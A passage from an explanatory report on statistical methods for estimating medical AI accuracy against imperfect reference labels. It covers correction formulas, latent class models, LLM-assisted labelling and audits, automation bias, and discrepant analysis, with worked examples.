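The third AI makes twice as many real mistakes, 1,000 against 500, yet scores better on both measures. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but the mechanism is realistic. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference usually caused limited bias in the measured difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. A buyer comparing two products should therefore ask whether either was trained on labels from the same people or software that produced the test labels.

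Changing the reference standard changed the ranking of real models in a study at Cambridge University Hospitals. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected 650 chest X-rays with their written reports. Two radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. The team ranked 34 models against each set of labels.

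For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the top model on the image labels ranked fourth on the report labels. For consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung, the top model on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. The models' ranking hardly changed for fluid around the lungs, the finding on which the image and report labels agreed best.

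Some of this movement may be chance. The two leading models for atelectasis had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73 against the image labels, with overlapping confidence intervals. When scores are this close, small changes in the labels can move a model several places. But the image and report labels differed a great deal. Of 165 X-rays with a positive image label for atelectasis, 123 had no positive label from the report.

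Both sets of labels are defensible. Radiologists write reports knowing the patient's history, while the labellers saw only the image. Fytas and colleagues recommend image labels for testing whether an AI detects visible findings, and report labels for testing whether it matches a clinical interpretation. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly when labelling reports for consolidation (kappa 0.94), but those labels agreed poorly with the image labels (about 0.22). Even a highly repeatable reference can rank models differently from an equally defensible one.

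A competition's winner can depend on who labels the reference data, even when the labellers do the same task. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* re-scored image-outlining competitions from 2015 in which more than one person drew the reference outlines, and compared the rankings that pairs of people produced. The rankings differed in 15% of the 13 comparisons when the organisers used the Dice score, and in 62% when they used a measure of the distance between outlines. These percentages are rough, because ten of the 13 comparisons came from a single competition in which five people drew the outlines.

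Reducing several opinions to one label can also change how methods rank. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the AUC and a related measure with soft labels. For several chest X-ray findings, this changed which of four image-recognition networks came first. In a test of methods for detecting wrong labels in skin images, one method dropped from second place to near the bottom, although the leader stayed the same. Rankings based on soft labels were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations, which is useful but does not make those rankings correct.

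## Correcting accuracy estimates when the reference standard is imperfect

If evaluators know how often the reference standard is wrong, they can sometimes estimate an AI's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. Gart and Buck published a method for this in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published an equivalent one in 1981 that uses the counts in a two-by-two table. Both methods assume conditional independence, so their estimates are biased when the AI and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

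### The correction formula

Let N be the number of cases. Of these, the AI and the reference both call a positive, only the AI calls b positive, only the reference calls c positive, and both call d negative. Se_R and Sp_R are the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, as before. Rearranged slightly, the formulas are:

Corrected sensitivity = [a − (1 − Sp_R) × (a + b)] / [(a + c) − (1 − Sp_R) × N]

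Corrected specificity = [d − (1 − Se_R) × (c + d)] / [(b + d) − (1 − Se_R) × N]

In the 10,000-case example with independent errors, a is 877.5, b is 522.5, c is 472.5 and d is 8,127.5. The reference labels 1,350 patients positive, 850 more than the 500 its 5% false positive rate would produce if nobody had the disease. Among the 1,400 patients the AI flags, the reference labels 877.5 positive, 807.5 more than the 70 the same rate would produce. Dividing 807.5 by 850 gives the true sensitivity, 95.0%. The second formula gives a specificity of 7,267.5 / 7,650, also 95.0%.

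Each diseased patient has a 90% chance of a positive label instead of 5%, and so adds 0.85 to the expected excess. An excess of 850 therefore means 1,000 diseased patients (850 / 0.85), and an excess of 807.5 among the patients the AI flagged means that 950 of them are diseased (807.5 / 0.85).

Corrected sensitivity depends on the specificity of the reference but not on its sensitivity. At low prevalence, small errors in Sp_R change the corrected sensitivity substantially. If the evaluators in this example assumed that Sp_R was 96% instead of 95%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 86.5%, and if they assumed 94%, they would get 105.8%. Corrected specificity is much more stable, and would be 96.4% even if they assumed that Se_R was 80% instead of 90%.

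Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that the error rates of the reference can come from earlier validation studies, experiments or field studies. The best source for an AI evaluation is usually a subsample of its own cases that also had a stronger test, because the patients and labellers are the same. Published rates are riskier because a test's accuracy depends on the population, as Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The sensitivity of the dental X-rays discussed earlier, for example, was 27% in one study and 55% in another. Lewis and Torgerson also advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures. Agreement between labellers can't supply the rates, because it sets only a lower limit on their average error.

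The same approach works for AI that returns a score instead of a yes or no. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) treats the scores of patients with positive labels as a mixture of scores from truly diseased and truly healthy patients, and does the same for negative labels. It also assumes conditional independence.

### What shared errors do to the correction

Now suppose that the AI and the reference err on the same patients as often as possible. The AI flags all 1,350 patients with a positive label and 50 others. The formula gives a sensitivity of (1,350 − 70) / 850, or about 151%, and a specificity of 101%.

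Evaluators can tell that something is wrong when the corrected sensitivity exceeds 100%, but a smaller overlap between the AI's errors and the label errors can go unnoticed. If the errors were independent, about 22 of the AI's 450 false alarms would fall on healthy patients with a positive label. If 60 did, the corrected sensitivity would be 99.4%, which is believable for an excellent AI, although the true figure is still 95%. The estimate exceeds 100% only when more than 65 of the false alarms fall on these patients.

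Evaluators can allow for shared errors by subtracting the agreements beyond what independence would produce from a and d at the start of each numerator. In the example, each extra agreement lowers the corrected sensitivity by 0.12 percentage points. If the errors overlap completely, there are 472.5 extra agreements, and subtracting them restores the 95%. But finding the number of extra agreements requires a better reference, so in practice evaluators can only try several values.

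### The formula on real data

In their 2021 simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet correction with one that Brenner published in 1996. When the index test and the reference made independent errors, the Staquet correction came close to the true accuracy whichever test was better, though they recommend more than 200 cases when the index test is better. Brenner's correction did worse than no correction. When the errors were correlated, both corrections performed poorly.

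They also reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV, which compared cytology (examining loose cells under a microscope) with a small tissue biopsy for finding precancerous changes in the anal canal. Both tests were positive in 40 patients, only cytology in 22, only biopsy in 22, and neither in 177. The investigators took the biopsy's sensitivity to be 74% and its specificity 91%:

| Cytology | Uncorrected | Staquet | Brenner |
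| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The higher figures that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues take as support for using cytology are weaker evidence than they appear. The biopsy's error rates came from a study of colposcopy, which examines the cervix. If the specificity of the anal biopsies were 95% instead of 91%, the corrected sensitivity would be 0.75. The published 95% interval around 0.89, from 0.79 to 0.95, matches the interval for a simple proportion of 62 patients. A standard approximation that allows for chance variation in all four counts gives an interval from about 0.69 to above 1, even if the biopsy's error rates are exactly right.

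The correction can also fail when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, the reference in the 10,000-case example would label about 585 patients positive, and the formula would subtract 500 from that count. Chance alone could shift the remaining 85 by about 46 in either direction. In the simulations, the average corrected sensitivity at 1% prevalence was in the trillions.

When two devices for detecting tooth decay were compared with visual inspection, their corrected sensitivities for deep decay were 1.04 and 1.09, even though sensitivity cannot exceed 1. Visual inspection had labeled 21 of 407 teeth positive, and the assumed error rate implied that about two of those labels were wrong. Yet one device flagged all 21 teeth and the other flagged 20. Possible explanations are chance, errors that the devices shared with visual inspection, or an incorrect assumed error rate.

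Inspection classified 92% of teeth as having early decay, although its assumed sensitivity was only 79.6%. Even if every tooth had been decayed, inspection should have detected only about 80% of them, so the estimated prevalence came out at 120%. After correction, one device's specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.04, which is between 0 and 1 only because its numerator and denominator were both negative. Evaluators should therefore check the corrected counts as well as the final estimates.

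### Quantitative bias analysis

When the error rates are uncertain, evaluators can repeat the correction over a range of plausible values and report all the results. This is called quantitative bias analysis. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* used it for commercial software that looks for strokes on head CT.

The study covered 1,419 scans from 1,260 emergency patients at a hospital in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The reference standard combined the consensus of two radiologists with follow-up scans, where available, and a neurologist's assessment at discharge. It labeled 201 scans as positive for a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The software flagged 119 of these and two of the other 1,218, so its measured sensitivity was 59.2% and its measured specificity was 99.8%.

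The team recalculated sensitivity for nine combinations of reference error rates (the 63.1% below follows from the published counts):

| Sensitivity of the reference | Specificity 97% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 97% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 99% | 72.8% | 63.1% | 59.6% |

The six impossible combinations required negative numbers of patients. If the reference missed 3% of strokes and the errors were independent, at least 3.6 of the 121 scans that the software flagged should have had a negative label, but only two did. The paper concludes that the reference must have found more than about 98.3% of strokes and that the study's main findings are robust.

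That conclusion is too strong. Even if the reference missed 3% of strokes, there would be two or fewer such scans up to 29% of the time by chance. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the software would catch strokes at its usual rate even when the radiologists missed them. According to the paper, up to a third of these strokes show no clear dark area on CT in the first hours. Radiologists and software could both miss them, and follow-up would not have caught them all.

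The team's second analysis drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates, with the reference's sensitivity centred on 92%. Only 15 pairs were possible, and they gave a median corrected sensitivity of 65.6%. Having so few usable pairs suggests that either the 92% figure or the assumption of independence is wrong. The team kept the assumption and concluded that the reference's sensitivity was above 92%.

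Suppose instead that the reference found 92% of strokes and gave no false positives. There would have been about 218 strokes, including 17 that the reference missed. If the software also missed almost all of those 17, its true sensitivity would be about 55%, lower than any figure in the table. A bias analysis should therefore vary the number of errors the software and the reference share, as well as the error rates. Otherwise its range of estimates can exclude the true value.

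### Latent class models

When the error rates of the reference are unknown, a latent class model can estimate them together with those of the other tests. It treats each patient's true status as unobserved, much as the Dawid–Skene method does when estimating experts' error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests are enough if researchers apply both to people from two populations.

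As before, a two-by-two table from one population supplies only three independent numbers for five unknowns, even if the tests err independently. A second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its prevalence. That makes six numbers and six unknowns, so the equations have a solution. For each population, the share of people positive on both tests is

p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

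where p is that population's prevalence, and the other three cells have similar formulas.

The method works only if the two populations have different prevalences, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently. Researchers must also know that the tests do better than guessing, because swapping "diseased" and "healthy" gives a second solution that fits the data equally well.

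Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test had an estimated sensitivity of 96.6% and specificity of 99.3%, and the Tine test had an estimated sensitivity of 96.9% and specificity of 98.4%. The sanatorium investigators had also tested 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis and found sensitivities of 97.0% for the Mantoux test and 96.7% for the Tine test.

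This check supports the sensitivities but provides no evidence about the specificities. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both tests in their example check for a hardened patch of skin after 48 hours, so a healthy person who reacts to one may well react to the other.

Suppose that a team tests the AI and the reference from the main example in two hospitals, where the prevalence is 10% and 50%, and that half of the AI's false positives are patients whom the reference also wrongly labels positive. The Hui–Walter method would estimate the specificity at 97.6% for the AI and 97.5% for the reference, although both are 95%. It would estimate the prevalences at 12.6% and 51.4%. All these estimates are plausible, and the model reproduces both hospitals' tables exactly.

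The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a design study for a cattle tuberculosis test, found that 50,000 samples from two populations with different prevalences would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about 5 percentage points. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

Three tests in one population also give a solution, with seven independent counts and seven unknowns. The model estimates accuracy from how strongly the test results correlate. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas and concludes that the estimates have no basis when the tests' errors are not independent. Adding two radiologists who read the same image as the AI would therefore be a poor way to reach three tests, because the model would count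 their shared mistakes as evidence of disease.

### Why models that fit equally well can disagree

Researchers can add terms to a latent class model for tests that tend to err together, but each term adds an unknown. Four tests in one population give 15 independent counts. A model that assumes the tests err independently already has nine unknowns, so the counts allow at most six extra terms. There are 12 possible terms, because four tests form six pairs and each pair could be dependent among diseased patients, healthy patients or both. Researchers therefore have to choose which terms to include, and different choices can fit the counts almost equally well but give different error rates.

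Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed data on 320 feverish patients in Thailand, some of whom had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each patient had a laboratory culture and four antibody tests, including one called ELISA. Four of the six models differed only in which patients the antibody tests could err together on:

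| Antibody tests may err together in | Sensitivity of culture | Specificity of ELISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 61% | 97% |
| Infected patients | 60% | 97% |
| Uninfected patients | 74% | 88% |
| Both groups | 67% | 95% |

The model in the last row predicted the data best, and the two above it predicted it almost as well. The three models' estimates of the sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74%.

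Statistical checks of fit often fail to identify the right model. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which erred together in diseased patients. They fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence and applied three common checks. The checks identified the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 50% to 65%. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the dependent tests, with a median error of 9 percentage points and errors of up to 40 in some settings.

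A large sample does not correct the bias from wrongly assuming that sources make errors independently. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 491,681 emergency admissions in Oxfordshire to estimate the accuracy of four ways of finding pneumonia in hospital records. Assuming independence, it estimated that the reasons doctors gave for prescribing antibiotics had a sensitivity of 73.3% and that the prevalence of pneumonia was 10.2%. A model that allowed for links between diagnostic codes and the other three sources fitted much better, and its estimates were 59.0% and 13.6%. The 95% intervals for both sensitivities extended only about one point either side, so neither interval came near the other estimate.

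Bayesian versions of these models also use prior information, such as a likely range for a test's specificity from earlier research. They can produce estimates even when there are more unknowns than counts, but those estimates then depend heavily on the prior information.

Latent class models can still be better than treating a weak reference as perfect. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, treating an imperfect culture as perfect underestimated the specificity of the antibody tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. Models that allowed for errors in culture did better, even when they wrongly assumed independence. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* describes a survey that reported abnormal chest X-rays in 98% of tuberculosis cases, but the survey's definition of a case relied partly on the X-ray. The figure was 80.8% when measured against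 laboratory tests alone, and the latent class estimate was only slightly higher.

### Choosing what to report

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles and drew up a flowchart for choosing a method. It sorts methods mainly by what reference information is available. For medical AI, the likelihood of shared errors deserves equal weight, because so many reference standards use the same image as the AI:

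| Situation | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| The team measured the reference's error rates in similar patients, the reference uses different information from the AI, and positive labels far outnumber the expected false positives | A corrected figure beside the measured one |
| The team knows the error rates only roughly, or some shared errors are likely | A range that covers plausible error rates and plausible numbers of shared errors |
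| The error rates are unknown, but the patients had at least three tests based on different information, or two such tests in populations with clearly different prevalences | Latent class estimates from several models, presented as a range |
| The error rates are unknown and the labels come from the image the AI reads | Positive and negative agreement with the labellers, without a claim about disease |

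The interval around a single corrected figure should include the uncertainty in the reference standard's error rates. One way to do this is to draw the rates at random from their intervals, resample the patients each time and repeat the correction a few thousand times. If many of the results are impossible, the team should report a range instead of a single figure.

The 2019 review recommends agreement only as an exploratory tool alongside other methods. Agreement estimates can also be uncertain. Olayinka estimated how often one AI would agree with a future pathologist about cell nuclei on breast cancer slides, using five pathologists' labels on slides from five patients. The AI agreed with the labels about 55% of the time. The estimated agreement with a future pathologist ranged from 41% to 65%, depending on the modelling assumptions. A team that reports agreement should therefore say how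 many labellers it used and how much agreement varied between them.

A team should publish the four counts in the two-by-two table, whichever figure it chooses to report. If someone later measures the labellers' error rates, other researchers can redo the correction without running the AI again.

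## Using AI to produce labels and to find label errors

To estimate how often a reference standard is wrong, a team needs some cases that experts have labelled with unusual care. Because expert time is scarce, many teams use software for part of the labelling. It can extract labels from existing reports, suggest labels for people to confirm, or search finished labels for mistakes. This saves a lot of work, but the software may make the same mistakes as the AI under test, especially if both learned from the same data.

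### Labels from clinical reports

Hospitals already hold many images with a radiologist's report attached. The oldest way to turn those reports into labels is to use a program with hand-written rules. The program searches each report for phrases linked to a finding, such as "fracture" or "broken rib", and then checks the surrounding words for signs that the radiologist ruled the finding out ("no evidence of") or was unsure ("cannot exclude"). The CheXpert software described earlier works this way. Rules fail on wording that nobody anticipated. A radiologist who read 1,200 reports that CheXpert had labelled "No Finding" agreed with only 64.1% of those labels.

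CheXbert, a later program, is a neural network trained on labels made by rules and by experts. A large language model doesn't need this training. The team describes each finding in a written instruction, or prompt, and the model returns "present" or "absent" for each one.

*Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 21 findings in chest X-ray reports. Six radiologists independently labelled 300 reports, and a label counted only if at least four of them agreed. The team then ran the language model Qwen3-14B on the same reports, studied its mistakes and rewrote the prompt with more synonyms, clearer definitions and worked examples. The average F1 score across the findings rose from 0.753 to 0.956. F1 is the same calculation as the positive agreement introduced earlier, so the many reports in which the model and the radiologists both call a finding absent do not inflate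 it. On the findings that CheXbert also covers, the language model outperformed CheXbert by 15.7 percentage points.

The 0.956 is probably too high. The team measured it on the same 300 reports it had used to improve the prompt, and it kept revising the prompt until the model reached a target of 90% accuracy on every finding. It also left out findings that the radiologists considered uncertain. Accuracy still varied by finding, with 99.3% for fractures, 94.3% for lung opacity, and 92.0% for tubes and other devices.

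A prompt tuned for one model can fail with another. With a prompt tuned for Qwen3-14B, GPT-3.5-turbo was right about an enlarged heart in only 47.7% of the reports, compared with 98.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers queried the other models in March 2025, so newer ones probably do better, but a team should still check its own combination of model, prompt and reports. Differences between hospitals' reports seem to cause less trouble. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions ran one model with one prompt on their own reports, and it performed consistently across sites.

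### Cleaning the CT-RATE labels

A language model can also check labels that already exist. CT-RATE is a large public collection of chest CT scans and their reports, with labels for 18 abnormalities mentioned in the reports. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 of the reports without showing it the existing labels. They instructed the model to mark a finding "present" if the report called it possible, and "absent" if the report did not mention it.

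The old and new labels matched on 96.4% of 439,812 label decisions, with a kappa of 0.88. Agreement was much lower for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4% with a kappa of 0.31. That finding accounts for about 5,000 of the nearly 16,000 mismatches. Many of those 5,000 seem to come from an unclear definition. Some reports labeled positive in CT-RATE mentioned only small lymph nodes, which are normal, and others used abbreviations such as "LAP".

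A radiology fellow then re-read three sets of reports, and a senior radiologist finalised the answers. The first set was 100 mismatches from the other 17 findings. GPT-5.4 was right in 72 of the 97 that had a clear winner. The second set was 100 mismatches on lymphadenopathy, where GPT-5.4 was right in 91 of 99. For the third set, the team drew 100 reports at random and labelled all 18 findings in each:

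| Labels | Average F1 | Average kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CT-RATE labels | 93.8% | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.1% | 0.940 |
| Majority of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.0% | 0.951 |

The original labels look poor in the mismatches but nearly as good as the new ones in the random reports. Both results are right because GPT-5.4 is usually correct when the two sets of labels differ, but they seldom differ. Only the random sample describes the dataset as a whole, and Yamagishi and colleagues warn against using the mismatches for that purpose. The random sample is also the only one of the three that could reveal mistakes shared by the old labels and the language model.

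### What the report leaves out

All of these checks compare a label with the text of a report, so they can show that software misread the report, but not that the radiologist overlooked something on the image or thought it wasn't worth mentioning. Labels taken from the report will have the same omissions even if the software makes no mistakes.

Omissions from the reports can be the larger problem. In the Cambridge study described earlier, only about a quarter of the X-rays on which radiologists saw atelectasis had a positive label from the report, and a better language model could not have raised that figure. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that they checked CT-RATE against the reports and not the scans, so a nodule that the original radiologist missed is still labeled "absent" after the cleaning.

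Misreadings are roughly independent of an AI's mistakes and usually lower its measured accuracy, while omitting faint findings that the AI also misses can raise it.

A similar problem arises when evaluators score AI that writes reports. Zhang and colleagues extract findings from the AI's report and from the radiologist's, then measure how well the findings match. If the AI correctly mentions a fracture that the radiologist left out, its score goes down.

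To separate the two errors, a team can take a random sample of cases and have one expert label the report and another label the image without seeing the report. Comparing the software's label with the first expert's gives the misreading rate. Comparing the two experts' labels gives a rough idea of what the reports omit, although some of the difference will be ordinary disagreement.

### When labellers see a suggestion

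Many labelling platforms show a label from an AI and ask a person to accept or correct it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

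| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which is more than a good product would get wrong, so the figures may not carry over to practice. But even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

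*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) is a controlled study of how often people change their minds after seeing a suggestion. In it, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training each labelled 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, 28 days apart, once with an AI and once without, in random order. The AI was deliberately mediocre. It was trained on other images from the public collection that supplied the X-rays, and it matched 70% of that collection's labels. In the AI session, students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with a confidence score and a heat map, and then gave a final answer.

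The students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers. By the collection's labels, 184 changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, and accuracy was 65.3% with the AI and 60.4% without it. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again without seeing the collection's labels. They graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, meaning neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. On the other 27, judged by the new grades, the students' accuracy was 80.8% with the AI and 78.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

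Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images. Students changed 12% of their answers on those and 7% on the clear ones, and 116 of the 142 changes moved towards the collection's label. The AI had learned the collection's labelling habits and passed them on to students in cases the experts could not decide. The new grades may not be better than the old ones, because the three graders agreed poorly before discussing the cases (kappa 0.18 on the five-grade scale). The AI might also have swayed radiologists less than students.

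The design of the labelling screen can also affect how many AI errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark it. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task was not medical, but on many medical platforms correcting a suggestion also takes more work than accepting it. For example, a suggested tumour outline can be accepted with one click but takes minutes to redraw.

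Doctors using a language model can have the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions without knowing that some of the model's answers were wrong. As the title indicates, the model improved their accuracy overall but also misled them.

Other studies are more reassuring. For *Digital Registrar*, pathologists labelled 893 cancer pathology reports with a language model's answers already filled in, and labelled 196 of the same reports without them. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average, with a median difference of zero, and the researchers found no systematic pull towards the model. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a randomised trial with 17 clinical research staff, an AI cut the median time to label a patient's notes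 from 428 to 242 seconds and improved accuracy and agreement. Both tasks involved finding facts stated in a text, so labellers could check a suggestion against a particular sentence, but they would have much less to check against when judging a faint shadow on an X-ray.

Better agreement is weak evidence here, however. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when every labeller saw the same suggestion.

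Suggestions can even make labels more accurate and a validation dataset less useful. Suppose 1,000 cases each have a yes-or-no answer and an AI is right on 900 of them. Labellers working alone are also right 90% of the time, and make their errors independently. With the AI's suggestions on the screen, they accept 50 of its 100 wrong answers and reject 18 of its 900 right ones, so only 68 labels are wrong instead of 100. The team then uses each set of labels to compare the AI with a rival product that is right 92% of the time and makes unrelated errors:

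| | True accuracy | Measured, labellers alone | Measured, labellers with suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that made the suggestions | 90% | 82.0% | 93.2% |
| Rival | 92% | 83.6% | 86.3% |

The better labels rank the two products in the wrong order, because the remaining errors are mostly the first AI's own.

For a validation dataset, the team should therefore use the answer that each labeller gives before seeing any suggestion, as with expert panels. If the budget only allows labellers to correct suggestions, the team should withhold the suggestions for a random share of cases, as the pathology team did, and compare the two groups of cases. The program that makes the suggestions should also not resemble any product the team plans to test.

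### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of returning to hospital. It has about 11,000 questions, 1,047 of them for testing, and covers 55 calculators. Software produced the labels in three steps. GPT-3.5 matched patients to suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the required facts from the notes, and ordinary code calculated the score.

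Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the labels and found mistakes at each step. In one case, GPT-4 recorded a haemoglobin of 17.1 as the patient's albumin, a different blood protein for which that value is impossible. The calculation starts from 136 − 101 − 5 = 30 and adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin), so the false albumin subtracted 32.75 and gave a label of −2.75. In another case, the code for a coma scale counted one item twice. A third question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low, so it had no sensible answer.

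The audit had three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each test label and the facts behind it. It did this five times per label, and the team flagged a label if at least four runs judged it wrong. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%). A doctor checked seven of them and agreed with all seven.
2. The same model recalculated every score from the notes and the question alone, again five times. The runs agreed well enough to give a new label for 887 cases. In 220 of these the new label differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model found that nobody could calculate the score from the notes. Together these 286 cases are 27.3% of the test set.
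3. Three doctors recalculated 50 of the disputed scores, one doctor per case, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the doctors in 37 cases (74%) and the originals in 10 (20%).

The 50 cases show that the recalculated labels are much better where the two sets conflict. They do not show how accurate either set is overall, because the team ranked the cases by how far the two labels differed and sampled from that list. The paper concludes that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to calculate, but this counts every dispute against the original label, and the doctors agreed with the original in 10 of the 50. If those 50 were typical of all 286 disputes, about 229 original labels (22%) would be wrong, plus an unknown number among the other cases.

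No doctor systematically checked those other cases, which include 601 where the old and new labels agreed and 160 where the five runs did not produce an agreed answer. The paper's error estimate for the whole test set counts all 761 as having old and new labels within 5% of each other, but the 160 have no new label to compare. The similar results of the first two phases are also weak confirmation, since the same model did both. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if the model consistently misread a scoring rule, all five runs would repeat the mistake.

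The team also graded four leading models from February 2026. They scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Part of that gain is surely real, but a language model made most of the new labels, so some of it could come from the graded models making the same mistakes as the labeling model.

To find out whether label errors also affect training, the team trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions. One copy earned rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones:

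| Test cases | Labels used for grading | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 887 cases | Recalculated by AI | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 disputed cases | Doctors | 38.4% | 51.9% |

Neither row gives an unbiased estimate of the benefit. The scores in the first row are based on labels from the same process that made the second model's training labels, so that model has an advantage even where those labels are wrong. The second row uses doctors' answers, but only on cases chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed. On three other medical tests, including two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the second model's advantage was about one percentage point. Changing the training labels clearly changed the model, but the size of the improvement on a typical question is uncertain.

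### Re-reading only the disputed cases

In discrepant analysis, researchers re-examine only the cases on which a test and its reference disagree, and accept the rest. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists typically advise against this because the resulting estimates are biased. The method seems efficient because at least one of the two must be wrong in every disputed case.

The bias arises because re-reading disputed cases can raise the AI's score but never lower it, whoever does the re-reading. If the re-reader overturns the label, the AI's answer is counted as correct instead of wrong, and if the re-reader upholds the label, the score stays the same. In the 10,000-case example with independent errors, the AI and the labels disagree on 995 patients. Settling those 995 by coin toss would raise measured sensitivity from 65.0% to about 83% and measured specificity from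 94.0% to 97%, which is higher than the true specificity of 95%.

Perfect re-reading does much better, but how much better depends on whether the AI and the labels share errors. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are 95% in every row:

| How the errors overlap | Sensitivity before | Specificity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 65.0% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
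| Half of the AI's false alarms are on healthy patients with a positive label; misses independent | 80.0% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| As much overlap as possible | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

When the AI's errors are independent of the label errors, discrepant analysis gives nearly the true accuracy. In the last row, the AI and the labels disagree on only 50 patients, all of whom have disease that the AI detected and the reference missed. The re-reader corrects all 50 labels, so the AI now matches every label in the dataset. The AI is wrong on 500 other patients, but their labels contain the same errors, so nobody re-reads them. Its measured accuracy is therefore 100%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

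Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ran an AI on 736,083 eye photographs from a Chinese national screening programme to identify diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral. Against the labels of the programme's trained graders, the AI had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 91.6%.

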